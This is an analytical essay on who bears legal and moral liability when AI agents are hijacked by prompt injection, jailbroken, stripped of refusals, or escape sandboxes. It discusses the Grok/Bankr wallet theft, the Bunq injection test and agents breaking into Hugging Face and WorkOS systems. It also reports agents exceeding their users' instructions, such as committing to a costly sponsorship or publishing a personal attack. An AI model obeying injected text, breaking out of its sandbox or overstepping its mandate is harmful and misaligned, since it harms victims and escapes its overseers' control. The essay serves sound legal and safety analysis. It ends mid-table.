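# Who is responsible for harm done by hijacked or deliberately unleashed AI agents

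## The parties, the attacks and the law in outline

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can carry out a task in several steps and act on other systems, such as by reading a mailbox, moving money or running code. It can do harm by mistake, like any software, or because somebody wants it to. An agent is hijacked when an outsider slips it instructions that turn it against the people it works for. It is deliberately unleashed when its own user removes its limits and either sets it to do harm or doesn't care whether it will. In both cases several people and companies contributed to the result, and courts have hardly begun to decide how to divide the blame and the compensation among them. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as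 OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

A theft in early May 2026 shows how quickly responsibility becomes hard to assign. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which answers posts on the social network X. Bankr is a separate service that moves cryptocurrency for people who write to its bot on X, and it automatically opens a wallet for every account that deals with it, including Grok's. An attacker posted a coded message and asked Grok to translate it and pass it on to Bankr's bot. The message was an order to send three billion tokens of a currency called DRB to the attacker's address, and the bot sent them from Grok's wallet. The tokens were worth about $174,000 at the time according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, and about $200,000 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. The theft worked through the way the AI interpreted what it read, as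 the OECD's incident monitor noted in *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Nobody had stolen a key or found a flaw in the currency's own code.

The attacker should clearly pay, if anyone can find him. Dividing responsibility between xAI and Bankr is harder, because each has an argument against the other. xAI trained Grok, which relayed a stranger's order, and Bankr treated Grok's post as authority to spend. Bankr's founder said publicly that an earlier version of its bot had ignored replies from Grok, to prevent this kind of chain between two AI systems, and that the block was lost when the company rewrote the software. He also said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, that Bankr held no keys to it, and that whoever controlled the X account controlled the money.

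Reports differ on whether the attacker gave the wallet its membership token, which would matter in court. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker first sent the wallet the token, and this switched on the agent's full power to make transfers. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the token was already there. If BeInCrypto's account is right, Bankr had built a system in which a stranger could widen an agent's permissions by sending it a token.

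### Who controls what

Four parties recur in these disputes, and each controls different things. The developer trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. It decides what the model will refuse and has the most influence over how readily the model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also monitor traffic and close accounts. The deployer is the business or person that builds the model into an application and puts the agent to work. It sets the agent's permissions, such as whether the agent can send mail or only read it, and whether a person must approve a payment first. The user gives the agent its task and any limits on that task. The attacker is an outsider who makes someone else's agent serve his own ends, and he controls only the text he places where the agent will read it.

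One party can fill more than one of these roles. A developer that sells its own agent to the public is also its deployer, and a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home is both deployer and user. The Grok theft blurs the roles further, because the attacker wrote to Grok openly, as any user might, and was an outsider only to Bankr.

### Three ways round an agent's limits

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's request and any document it reads as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information.

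*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Anyone who sends a customer money also writes the description that goes with the transfer. The testers found that a two-cent transfer with the right words in that field could make the assistant deliver a convincing fraudulent message the next time the customer asked about recent transactions. The testers' firm sells protection for AI agents, so they have an interest in the problem looking large, but the mechanism is well established. The case matters for liability because the customer acted innocently, only asking the bank's own assistant about their own account.

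Developers can make prompt injection rarer through training, but they have not eliminated it. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes another attack on Grok that stole users' chats and personal information. The attack still worked in August, although xAI had known of it since June, and the outlet concluded more generally that language models cannot solve the root causes of prompt injection. If that is right, any argument about fault has to start from the fact that developers cannot honestly promise an immune model and deployers cannot buy one.

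Some incidents look like injection but are more ordinary security failures. Over nearly seven weeks, attackers used Meta's AI support chatbot to compromise up to 20,225 Instagram accounts, as The Decoder reported in *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. The attackers asked the chatbot directly, without hidden text, and a faulty recovery tool behind it sent password-reset links to unverified email addresses. A lawyer could argue the case much as if the chatbot had been a web form.

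A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike in a hijacking, the deceiver is the agent's own user. When the developer hosts the model, training is only one of its defences. OpenAI (2026), for instance, described separate programs, called classifiers, that run alongside its public products and screen a model's work for high-risk hacking. A user who jailbreaks a hosted model has therefore usually got past several barriers, and the developer usually has a record of it.

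An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its tendency to refuse certain requests is encoded in those parameters, so anyone who has them can remove it through further training or editing. Classifiers and account checks run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy runs without them unless its new owner replaces them. The developer also cannot see what the copy does or recall it. Developers therefore have much less control over an open-weight model after release than over a hosted one, even if both refuse the same requests at first.

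### The four standing cases

Four invented cases cover most of the ground.

In the payroll case, the example of a hijacked agent, a payroll company builds an assistant on a model rented from a developer. The assistant can open the records of everyone whose wages the company handles, and it can send email without a person's approval. The developer has warned its customers that hidden instructions sometimes get through. A clerk asks the assistant to deal with the inbox, where an email from an outsider contains hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and sends out the records of 40,000 people. Nobody ever traces the attacker, and the loss comes to $10 million, or $250 a person, which is too little for most of them to sue over alone.

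In the jailbreak case, a user holds an account with a developer that hosts its own model. The developer trained the model to refuse to break into other people's computers. The user gets around this training with a false story, and the model breaks into a clinic's systems. The developer was running safeguards at the time, but they failed.

In the stripped-model case, a user downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and sets it to extort money from strangers. He runs it on his own machine, so there is no host. The developer knew that people do this to open-weight models but knew nothing about this user, who has few assets.

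The loose-instruction case is included for comparison, because its user means no harm. He wants a sold-out booking, tells an agent to get it without limiting how, and stops paying attention. The agent breaks into the booking system, though nobody tricked it or removed a safeguard.

In the autumn of 2026, a security researcher was running hacking benchmarks with ARTEX, an AI framework for testing defences, when the agent left its isolated environment and got into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that supplies software infrastructure to developers. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, and on 30 October the agent pulled customer records in bulk. *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the company's account, which relies on what the researcher told it. WorkOS said the researcher never meant the agent to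 touch its systems, and it listed four security gaps that had let the agent in. A court dividing the loss would have to consider WorkOS's carelessness as well as the researcher's.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known AI break-in of 2026 fits none of the four cases. Hugging Face runs an online hub where people store and share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no open connection to the internet. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

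On 8 July agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They searched for solutions to the test problems, picked up login credentials that people had left exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked its agents to the intrusion a day later.

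OpenAI described these as actions "that no human directed" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No attacker fed the agents text, and no user wanted a break-in. The same company was developer, deployer and user, so this case does not raise the hard problem of the payroll case, which was how to split a loss between several parties and a vanished criminal. The remaining questions are whether OpenAI took enough care and, if it did, whether it should pay anyway.

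OpenAI's own technical report contains much that a critic could use to argue that the company took too little care. In late May an internal team saw agents getting internet access that they were not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents then overloaded the package service until it failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, one day before the escape. The company concedes that with hindsight some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, though it adds that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand what the agents had been doing. Any such list of missed signals is partly shaped by hindsight, but the June alert is hard to dismiss on that ground because the people who saw it correctly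 identified the cause at the time.

On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group filed in a California state court and alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI called the suit without merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). In November four nonprofits brought a broader case against five AI companies with Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which seeks an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either case, so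 even a complete victory for the plaintiffs might leave open who must compensate a company hacked by someone else's agent.

### The minimum of law

Those lawsuits belong to civil law, in which the injured party, or someone else the law allows to sue, seeks compensation or an injunction. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and the penalty may be prison or a fine. American prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in civil cases, where the claimant normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, such as acting knowingly or intentionally. In the payroll case the attacker plainly had such a state of mind, but the payroll company did not, however sloppy it was. The difficulty of proving a guilty state of mind has also made prosecutors cautious about the break-ins of 2026.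 During the Hugging Face intrusion one agent's logged reasoning included the words "This is arguably unauthorized", but that log entry falls well short of showing what any person at OpenAI knew.

Most civil claims against a careless company rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove four things.

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant an obligation to take care. The payroll company chose to hold these people's records, which helps them show one. The developer never dealt with them.
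- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or business would have taken in its position. Letting an assistant email thousands of records with no human check is the obvious candidate.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it is closely enough connected to the breach for a court to charge the defendant with it. The attacker's crime makes trouble at this point, because a court may treat a later act as a superseding cause, one that frees the earlier careless party from liability for the result.
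- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate. People whose stolen records nobody has misused yet often have a fight on their hands.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, that if you own a tiger and leave the cage unlocked, you are responsible for what it does because you knew what it could do. That is a negligence argument, because the fault lies in leaving the cage unlocked. Under the traditional common-law rule for wild animals, the owner of an escaped tiger pays for the mauling even if the cage had a good lock. Whether AI developers should be held to that rule or only required to take reasonable precautions is among the largest disagreements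 in the field, and Nelson himself was not sure he would go as far as the tiger comparison.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong because of the relation between them. The standard example is an employer, who pays when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised with perfect care. This rule is hard to extend by analogy to a deployer and its AI agent, because the employer answers for a wrong that a person committed, and an AI agent is not a person in law.

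Nobody can sue the agent itself, because only a legal person can owe a debt or be a defendant in an ordinary lawsuit. The United States and the European Union both count human beings and companies as legal persons, but not AI systems. Making agents legal persons would achieve little on its own, since an agent has no bank account from which to pay damages. Admiralty law does allow a claimant to sue a ship, but a court can seize a ship and sell it. Stan remarked in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) that the law would have been clear if a human being had broken into Hugging Face. With an agent, the claimant has to find a person or company behind it and a legal reason why that person or company should pay.

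In most of the standing cases, the natural choice is the person who intended the harm, but the victim often can't recover damages from him. The payroll attacker is unidentified, and a judgment against the man with the stripped model would be worth little. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay damages or are impossible to find or sue. The Grok theft was a lucky exception. About 80% of the funds came back, though a group of DRB holders maintains that the attacker offered to return them only after the community had obtained his personal details. The 40,000 people in the payroll case have no such details about their attacker. That leaves the payroll company, which did not want their records to be taken, and the developer, which had never heard of them. If either pays, it will be largely for what a stranger did.

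## Who deserves blame when an agent has been manipulated

A person may have to pay for harm someone else caused without deserving blame for it. If a four-year-old breaks a neighbour's window, the child's mother may owe the neighbour a new pane even if she watched the child as closely as anyone could, but few people would say she had done wrong.

A person is blameworthy for a harm if she did something wrong that led to it and has no good excuse, such as lack of control or unavoidable ignorance. She is answerable if others may fairly ask her what she did and why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this moral accountability and think people should want it, since giving reasons is part of living among others. She can also have a duty to compensate the victim for the loss, even if she was not at fault. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and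 the Retribution Gap* (2016), points out that strict liability, vicarious liability or a social insurance fund could compensate people injured by robots even when nobody deserves punishment.

In the payroll case these burdens fall on different people. The attacker deserves the blame, but he has vanished and won't be explaining his actions to anyone. The payroll company owes 40,000 people an explanation of why its assistant could email their records without a human check. Its managers may fairly ask the clerk what he typed, and his answer will clear him. Compensation might come from the company, the developer or an insurer.

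### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that AI upsets the practice of blame is older than language models. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies in the manual what the machine will do, which passes control of it to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement, because nobody can specify beforehand what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers.

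1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. When an autonomous machine does harm, no human had that control and knowledge.
3. The machine is not a fit target for blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame.

Sparrow defends the premise about machines by arguing that blaming something makes sense only if one could punish it, and that punishing it requires that it can suffer in a way people would take seriously. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to bear the guilt. The premise seems to hold for the agents of 2026, because few victims would regard it as justice if a company retrained an agent or switched it off.

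The premise about human control does not hold for the payroll attacker. Matthias observed that as programmers lose influence over a machine, its surroundings gain influence. He had in mind large numbers of users and changing conditions, but in a hijacking the surroundings include a person who planned the harm. The attacker can't be sure that his email will work, but a sniper who might have missed is still fully to blame when he hits. The users in the jailbreak and stripped-model cases are also fully to blame, even though they may not know which commands the agent will run, just as an arsonist is to blame even if he doesn't know which room will burn first.

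Sparrow also makes the stronger claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. If that applied to the payroll assistant, neither the attacker nor anyone else would be responsible. This is a good reason to deny that the assistant is autonomous in Sparrow's sense, and he leaves open how far existing machines are.

The argument is strongest when the user gave loose instructions, no stranger intervened, and the user wanted a booking and did not intend a break-in. Real cases have begun to appear. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. In another of Yao's cases, a software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent reportedly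 wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer that its operator had not reviewed. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers how much instructions leave unstated. He imagines telling an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment, and asks what implicit limits apply. Anyone giving that order to a human employee would assume that it ruled out fraud.

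Even so, somebody decided to run the agent, and that person may be to blame for the decision even if nobody foresaw the particular act. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a commander who sends out a weapon he knows to be unpredictable can be culpable when it kills civilians. Sparrow similarly concedes that if a weapon's makers disclose that it may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who deploy it anyway. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

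After these concessions, the main remaining problem is that the user who typed one lazy sentence did something only slightly wrong, while the break-in may do enormous damage. Danaher likewise argues that any blame that reaches robot makers may be too weak to match the gravity of the harm.

Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society can live with this. They compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. Prompt injection supports their reply. If no developer can supply a model that is immune to it, many of the precautions must limit what an agent can do once someone has fooled it, and setting those limits is as much a business decision as a technical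 one.

A different reply is that these machines don't act independently, because people give them their goals, supervise them and can stop them. An adult who takes a child along to rob a bank is responsible even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work. On this view, the useful questions are who set the machine's goal, who could have stopped it and who understood how it worked. In an ordinary deployment, the answer is a small group of people who are at least cooperating. But in the payroll case, the attacker set the goal, the company could have stopped the assistant, and the developer understood the model best.

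### The stranger's free choice

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined how courts and ordinary people trace a harm to its cause. They held that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act, intended to exploit the situation, normally breaks the link between the first person's conduct and the harm. In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette into bracken. As the fire is dying out, a stranger pours petrol on it and the forest burns down. On their account, the stranger rather than the smoker caused the forest fire.

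The payroll attacker resembles the man with the petrol. If this voluntary-intervention principle were applied strictly, the company would be to blame for sloppy permissions but not for the loss of the records. The attacker would still be to blame for that loss, because the assistant's action was not a free and informed choice.

The principle fits badly, though, where someone's job is to guard against deliberate acts. A night watchman who goes home early can't excuse himself by saying that the burglar acted freely, because he was hired to guard against burglars. Hart and Honoré accepted that people can be responsible for giving others the opportunity to do harm. The payroll company is much more like the watchman than the smoker, because it had custody of other people's records and its supplier had warned it. Lawyers argue over the same question using the term "superseding cause".

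A developer that hosts its own model also has some responsibility to watch for misuse, but it doesn't deserve blame for every misuse it fails to stop. In the jailbreak case, the safeguards were running and the user got past them, which on its own is weak evidence that the developer was at fault. The developer would deserve much more blame if it had known about that particular false story for months and done nothing.

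The developer in the stripped-model case has abandoned its duty altogether. The natural charge against it is complicity, which means contributing to someone else's wrong. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. A contributor's blame depends on how bad the main wrong was, how much the contribution mattered to it, whether the contributor acted voluntarily and knew or should have known what they were contributing to, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

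By these measures the developer is complicit, but only to a limited degree. It released the model voluntarily and knew the general risk, but it knew nothing of this extortionist and did not want him to succeed. How much the release mattered depends on empirical facts, above all whether he could have done the same with another model that was already available. Tort law has a related but narrower idea. Yao explains that, under a leading American summary of the law, people are liable if they act in a common design or give substantial assistance to another's breach of duty.

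### Many hands, and the nearest pair

"The company" and "the developer" are each organisations in which dozens of employees may have played some part. Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that when many officials contribute in different ways to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands. The Grok theft may be an example, since quite possibly no single employee at Bankr decided to remove the block on replies from Grok.

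*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposedly new responsibility gap reduces to the old problem of organizations causing harm for which no individual is to blame, unless one accepts that groups can themselves be responsible. That seems right for much of what goes wrong inside an organization that deploys AI agents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies caused such harm long before neural networks, but add that opaque AI makes it even harder for any individual to foresee the result.

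Thompson preferred to ask what each person caused and what each person willed. He thought that the two familiar answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody together, both distort the idea of responsibility. In the payroll company, his approach would mean finding out who gave the assistant permission to send mail, who read the developer's warning and who decided against an approval step. If one manager did all three, most of the responsibility would be his.

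Danaher considers a rule under which senior managers would accept something like a military commander's responsibility for whatever their company's robots do. The rule would encourage caution, and it would be fairer than blaming managers without notice, because they would know the terms before entering the business. But Danaher warns that it can clash with people's sense of who deserves punishment, because a chief executive who had demanded every sensible safeguard would still take the blame.

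The pressure to find a culprit is strong. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms, even when doing so left them worse off, and tended to match the penalty to how blameworthy the offender was. His retribution gap is the mismatch between this desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it. He thinks deserving punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness would not be enough. In the payroll case, unlike the ones he had in mind, somebody does deserve punishment but can't be found. That difference may not matter much to the 40,000 victims, and the danger Danaher foresees, that people will settle on a scapegoat, is the same.

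The clerk is the most likely scapegoat. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in complex automated systems and their media coverage, and found a pattern of assigning responsibility to a person who had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the idea, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. An investigator who starts from the log will reach the clerk first, because his name is on the request and he was logged in when the records were sent out. But he could not see the hidden text and did not choose the assistant's permissions.

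The person nearest the machine can still be to blame. Yao recounts *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Those lawyers could have looked the cases up, and checking citations was their job. The clerk had no comparable way to check. To avoid both scapegoating and impunity, a company has to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a condition they call tracing, under which at least one person should understand the system's limits, be aware of her own responsibility, and be able to act on it for each significant action the system takes. An employee who clicks "approve" on hundreds of requests an hour would not meet this condition.

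### Whether manipulation excuses the agent

A hijacked assistant may seem to be a victim too, and philosophers have debated at length whether manipulated people deserve blame for what they do. The most famous argument in that debate comes from Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001), which imagines a man called Plum who commits a murder in four versions of a story. In the first, neuroscientists control his brain states directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him rigorously to reason selfishly. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man whose character and choices follow from earlier causes, as everyone's do if determinism is true. Most readers excuse Plum in the first story. Pereboom argues that no difference between one story and the next is large enough to make him blameworthy, so he isn't blameworthy in the last one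 either. Some critics start from the last story instead, and conclude that even the manipulated Plum is responsible if he can still respond to reasons.

Little of this applies directly to the payroll assistant. The argument is about whether manipulation removes blame from someone who could otherwise be blamed, and the assistant could not be blamed in the first place. If AI agents did one day qualify for blame, Pereboom's argument would be easier to make about them than about humans, because developers deliberately shape an agent's dispositions in training even if nobody later hijacks it. It would be odd to excuse an agent because an outsider had shaped its behaviour for five minutes, but blame it when its developer had done so for months.

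The comparison with people is more useful for deciding which humans to blame. An attacker who hides instructions in an email is like someone who forges an order from the boss. A jailbreaker who tells the model a false story is like a man who persuades a locksmith that he has lost the key to his own flat. Someone who removes a model's refusals is more like Pereboom's neuroscientists. When a locksmith falls for the story, people ask whether he should have checked for identification. Asking this of a model is pointless, so the question goes instead to the people who decided what the model would check and what it could do without checking. Criminal law can similarly hold a person responsible for acting through an innocent intermediary.

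### Ranking the blame

In the payroll case, the attacker deserves by far the most blame. The people at the payroll company who let the assistant send records in bulk without approval, despite a warning, come second. Whether they were grossly negligent or only careless depends on how clear the warning was and how easy it would have been to add a check. The developer comes third because it disclosed the weakness to a customer that could act on the information. It would deserve more blame if it had buried the warning in its terms while advertising the model for unattended email. The clerk deserves no blame.

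The user is the one clear culprit in the jailbreak case. The developer deserves a little blame if it neglected a weakness it knew about, and none otherwise. The clinic did not wrong the man who broke in, but it may have wronged its patients if its security was poor.

In the stripped-model case, the user again deserves by far the most blame, and arguably more than the jailbreaker, because he set out to extort money and prepared the tool himself. The developer deserves more blame than a host whose working safeguards failed, because it knowingly gave up the power to intervene. How much more depends on what the model could do at release and how much the release benefited everyone else. It is hard to fault a developer for releasing a weak model that thousands of researchers use, even if one person uses it for extortion.

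Nobody deserves severe blame in the loose-instruction case, and which of the two candidates deserves more is open to argument. The user asked for a booking that he knew was sold out, which should have made him wonder how the agent would get one. But an ordinary customer can expect a commercial assistant not to break into computers, just as he would expect a human travel agent not to. If a company sold him the agent as safe to leave alone, the company deserves more blame than he does, because it knew far more about how the agent behaves when it can't complete a task honestly. A hobbyist who assembles his own agent, gives it wide permissions and leaves it unattended overnight deserves the larger share himself.

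## When an agent's acts count as its deployer's

If the clerk in the payroll case had emailed out the 40,000 records himself, the victims' lawyers would probably have started with his employer's vicarious liability. But an AI agent sent them, so the lawyers would first have to show that vicarious liability applies to software. The rule comes from agency law, which deals with one person acting for another.

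### Principals, agents and employees

In agency law, a principal delegates to an agent, who acts for her. A legal agent is a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent is an agent only in the computing sense. The standard American text, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, summarises the case law. The American Law Institute published it in 2006, and courts often follow it. Under its definition, which Kolt quotes, the principal must indicate that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent must consent.

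An agent's contract binds the principal if the agent has authority to make it. He has actual authority if he reasonably believes, because of what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to make the contract. He has apparent authority if the other side reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that he may make it. A shop that puts a man in uniform behind its counter has to honour the sales he makes, even if the manager privately told him to stop selling.

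The man whose AI agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos had given it no actual authority to spend that much. The organisers could have argued that it had apparent authority because he let it negotiate in his name. The dispute seems to have ended without going to court. According to Yao, he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In the Grok theft, Bankr would have a weaker argument for apparent authority. Bankr had opened the wallet and decided that a post from Grok would count as an order, so it would struggle to show that anything xAI said or did led it to believe Grok had authority.

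Agency law also covers torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence or defamation. An employer is liable only for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, controls how employees do it and can insure against the losses. A client isn't normally liable for the torts of an independent contractor, who promises a result and chooses his own methods. Courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by who has the right to control how the work gets done.

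In 1834 an English judge said that a master would not be liable for a servant "on a frolic of his own", and lawyers still distinguish a frolic from a detour. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of his way for a sandwich is on a detour, and his employer is liable if he hits someone. If he takes the van to the seaside for the weekend, he is on a frolic and the employer is not liable. Under the current Restatement, an act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

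Employer liability varies across European countries. A French employer cannot avoid liability by proving that it supervised the employee well, but section 831 of the German Civil Code allows this defense if the employer also chose the employee carefully.

### Why software is not an agent in law

The Restatement's commentary expressly excludes computer programs because they cannot have rights or owe duties. It treats programs as instruments of their users, so a user whose program malfunctions is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool, even if nobody expected the malfunction.

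Treating an AI agent as a tool could give companies a reason to replace people with software. Someone who uses a tool generally pays only for their own carelessness, whereas an employer also pays for its employees' carelessness. A payroll company might therefore avoid paying for an AI assistant's mistake when it would have had to pay for a clerk's. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that nobody should be able to lower the standard of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. They think AI programs lack intentions, so they would judge what the programs do by objective standards and hold the people who use them responsible.

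Kolt instead uses agency law to work out where delegation to AI is likely to go wrong. A human agent may know things the principal doesn't, use discretion badly or be disloyal, and Kolt finds versions of these problems in AI agents. He warns that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may fail with software that works at superhuman speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

A tribunal can hold a company responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the refund. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable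 submission because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline itself had taken too little care to keep the information there accurate. The decision did not make companies vicariously liable for their AI, though it is often cited as if it did, and it binds no other court. It helps a customer who relied on what a company's software told him, but it would help the 40,000 people much less, because they never dealt with the assistant.

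California has removed a similar excuse by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was at fault and should bear part of the loss. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim.

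AB 316 would therefore matter most in the loose-instruction case, where the user would first want to argue that the agent did it by itself. The payroll company can argue that a human criminal did it, a better defense, which the statute doesn't bar.

Congress has not resolved this uncertainty either. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would let consumers use AI agents to deal with large online platforms, and would require those agents to follow instructions and keep auditable records. But as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when it acts without authorisation. The firm expects prompt injection to cause some of the disputes over these questions.

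### The payroll assistant as an employee

If a court treated the payroll assistant like an employee, the result would depend on which kind of misled or disloyal employee it most resembled.

In 2016 someone posing as Snapchat's chief executive emailed its payroll department and got employees' pay data. A clerk who falls for such a trick is trying to do his job, so his act is within the scope of employment. His employer is vicariously liable if he was careless, but not if the trick would have fooled any sensible clerk, because then he committed no tort.

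By contrast, an employer is usually not vicariously liable for what a bribed employee does. If a rival pays the clerk to copy the records, the clerk is acting for himself and the rival, so his employer is not vicariously liable under the Restatement's test. Courts have treated personal grudges in much the same way. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge against the supermarket, his employer, posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable for the leak, although it had given him the data as part of his job.

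Employers sometimes lend workers to each other, as when a firm hires out a crane with its operator. If the operator drops a load, courts ask which firm had the right to control that piece of work. This test points to the payroll company rather than the developer, because the payroll company set the assistant's task and permissions. Lending requires the employer's consent, so the attacker did not borrow the assistant, despite controlling it at the decisive moment. The attacker was more like a car thief. Under French law, a person who has custody of a thing is liable for the harm it does, but in the *Franck* case of 1941 the country's highest civil court held that the owner of a stolen car had lost custody to the thief. Whether software counts as a thing under this rule is disputed.

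The analogies lead to different results because the rules on deceived and bribed employees depend on whom the employee meant to serve, while the rule on lent employees depends on who had the right to direct him. A hijacking changes whose instructions the assistant follows but gives it no motive of its own, such as a bribe or a grudge. The deceived employee is the closest match, since the assistant processed the attacker's text as part of its job for the company. Under that analogy, the company is liable only if the assistant's mistake counts as careless, and it is far from clear what carelessness means for software.

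Some American courts use another test, under which the company would be liable if the harm was a characteristic risk of its enterprise. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened valves in its drydock and caused heavy damage. He wasn't serving any Coast Guard purpose, but the court held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship there. Being fooled by a stranger's email is just as characteristic a risk of using an AI agent that reads strangers' emails. This seems a better reason to hold the payroll company vicariously liable than any of the employee analogies, though courts that follow the Restatement's purpose test may not accept it.

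### Yao's framework

Yao proposes starting from what passed between the person and the AI agent. His framework has three categories, each with its own legal rules.

| Kind of interaction | What happens | Who is likely to pay |
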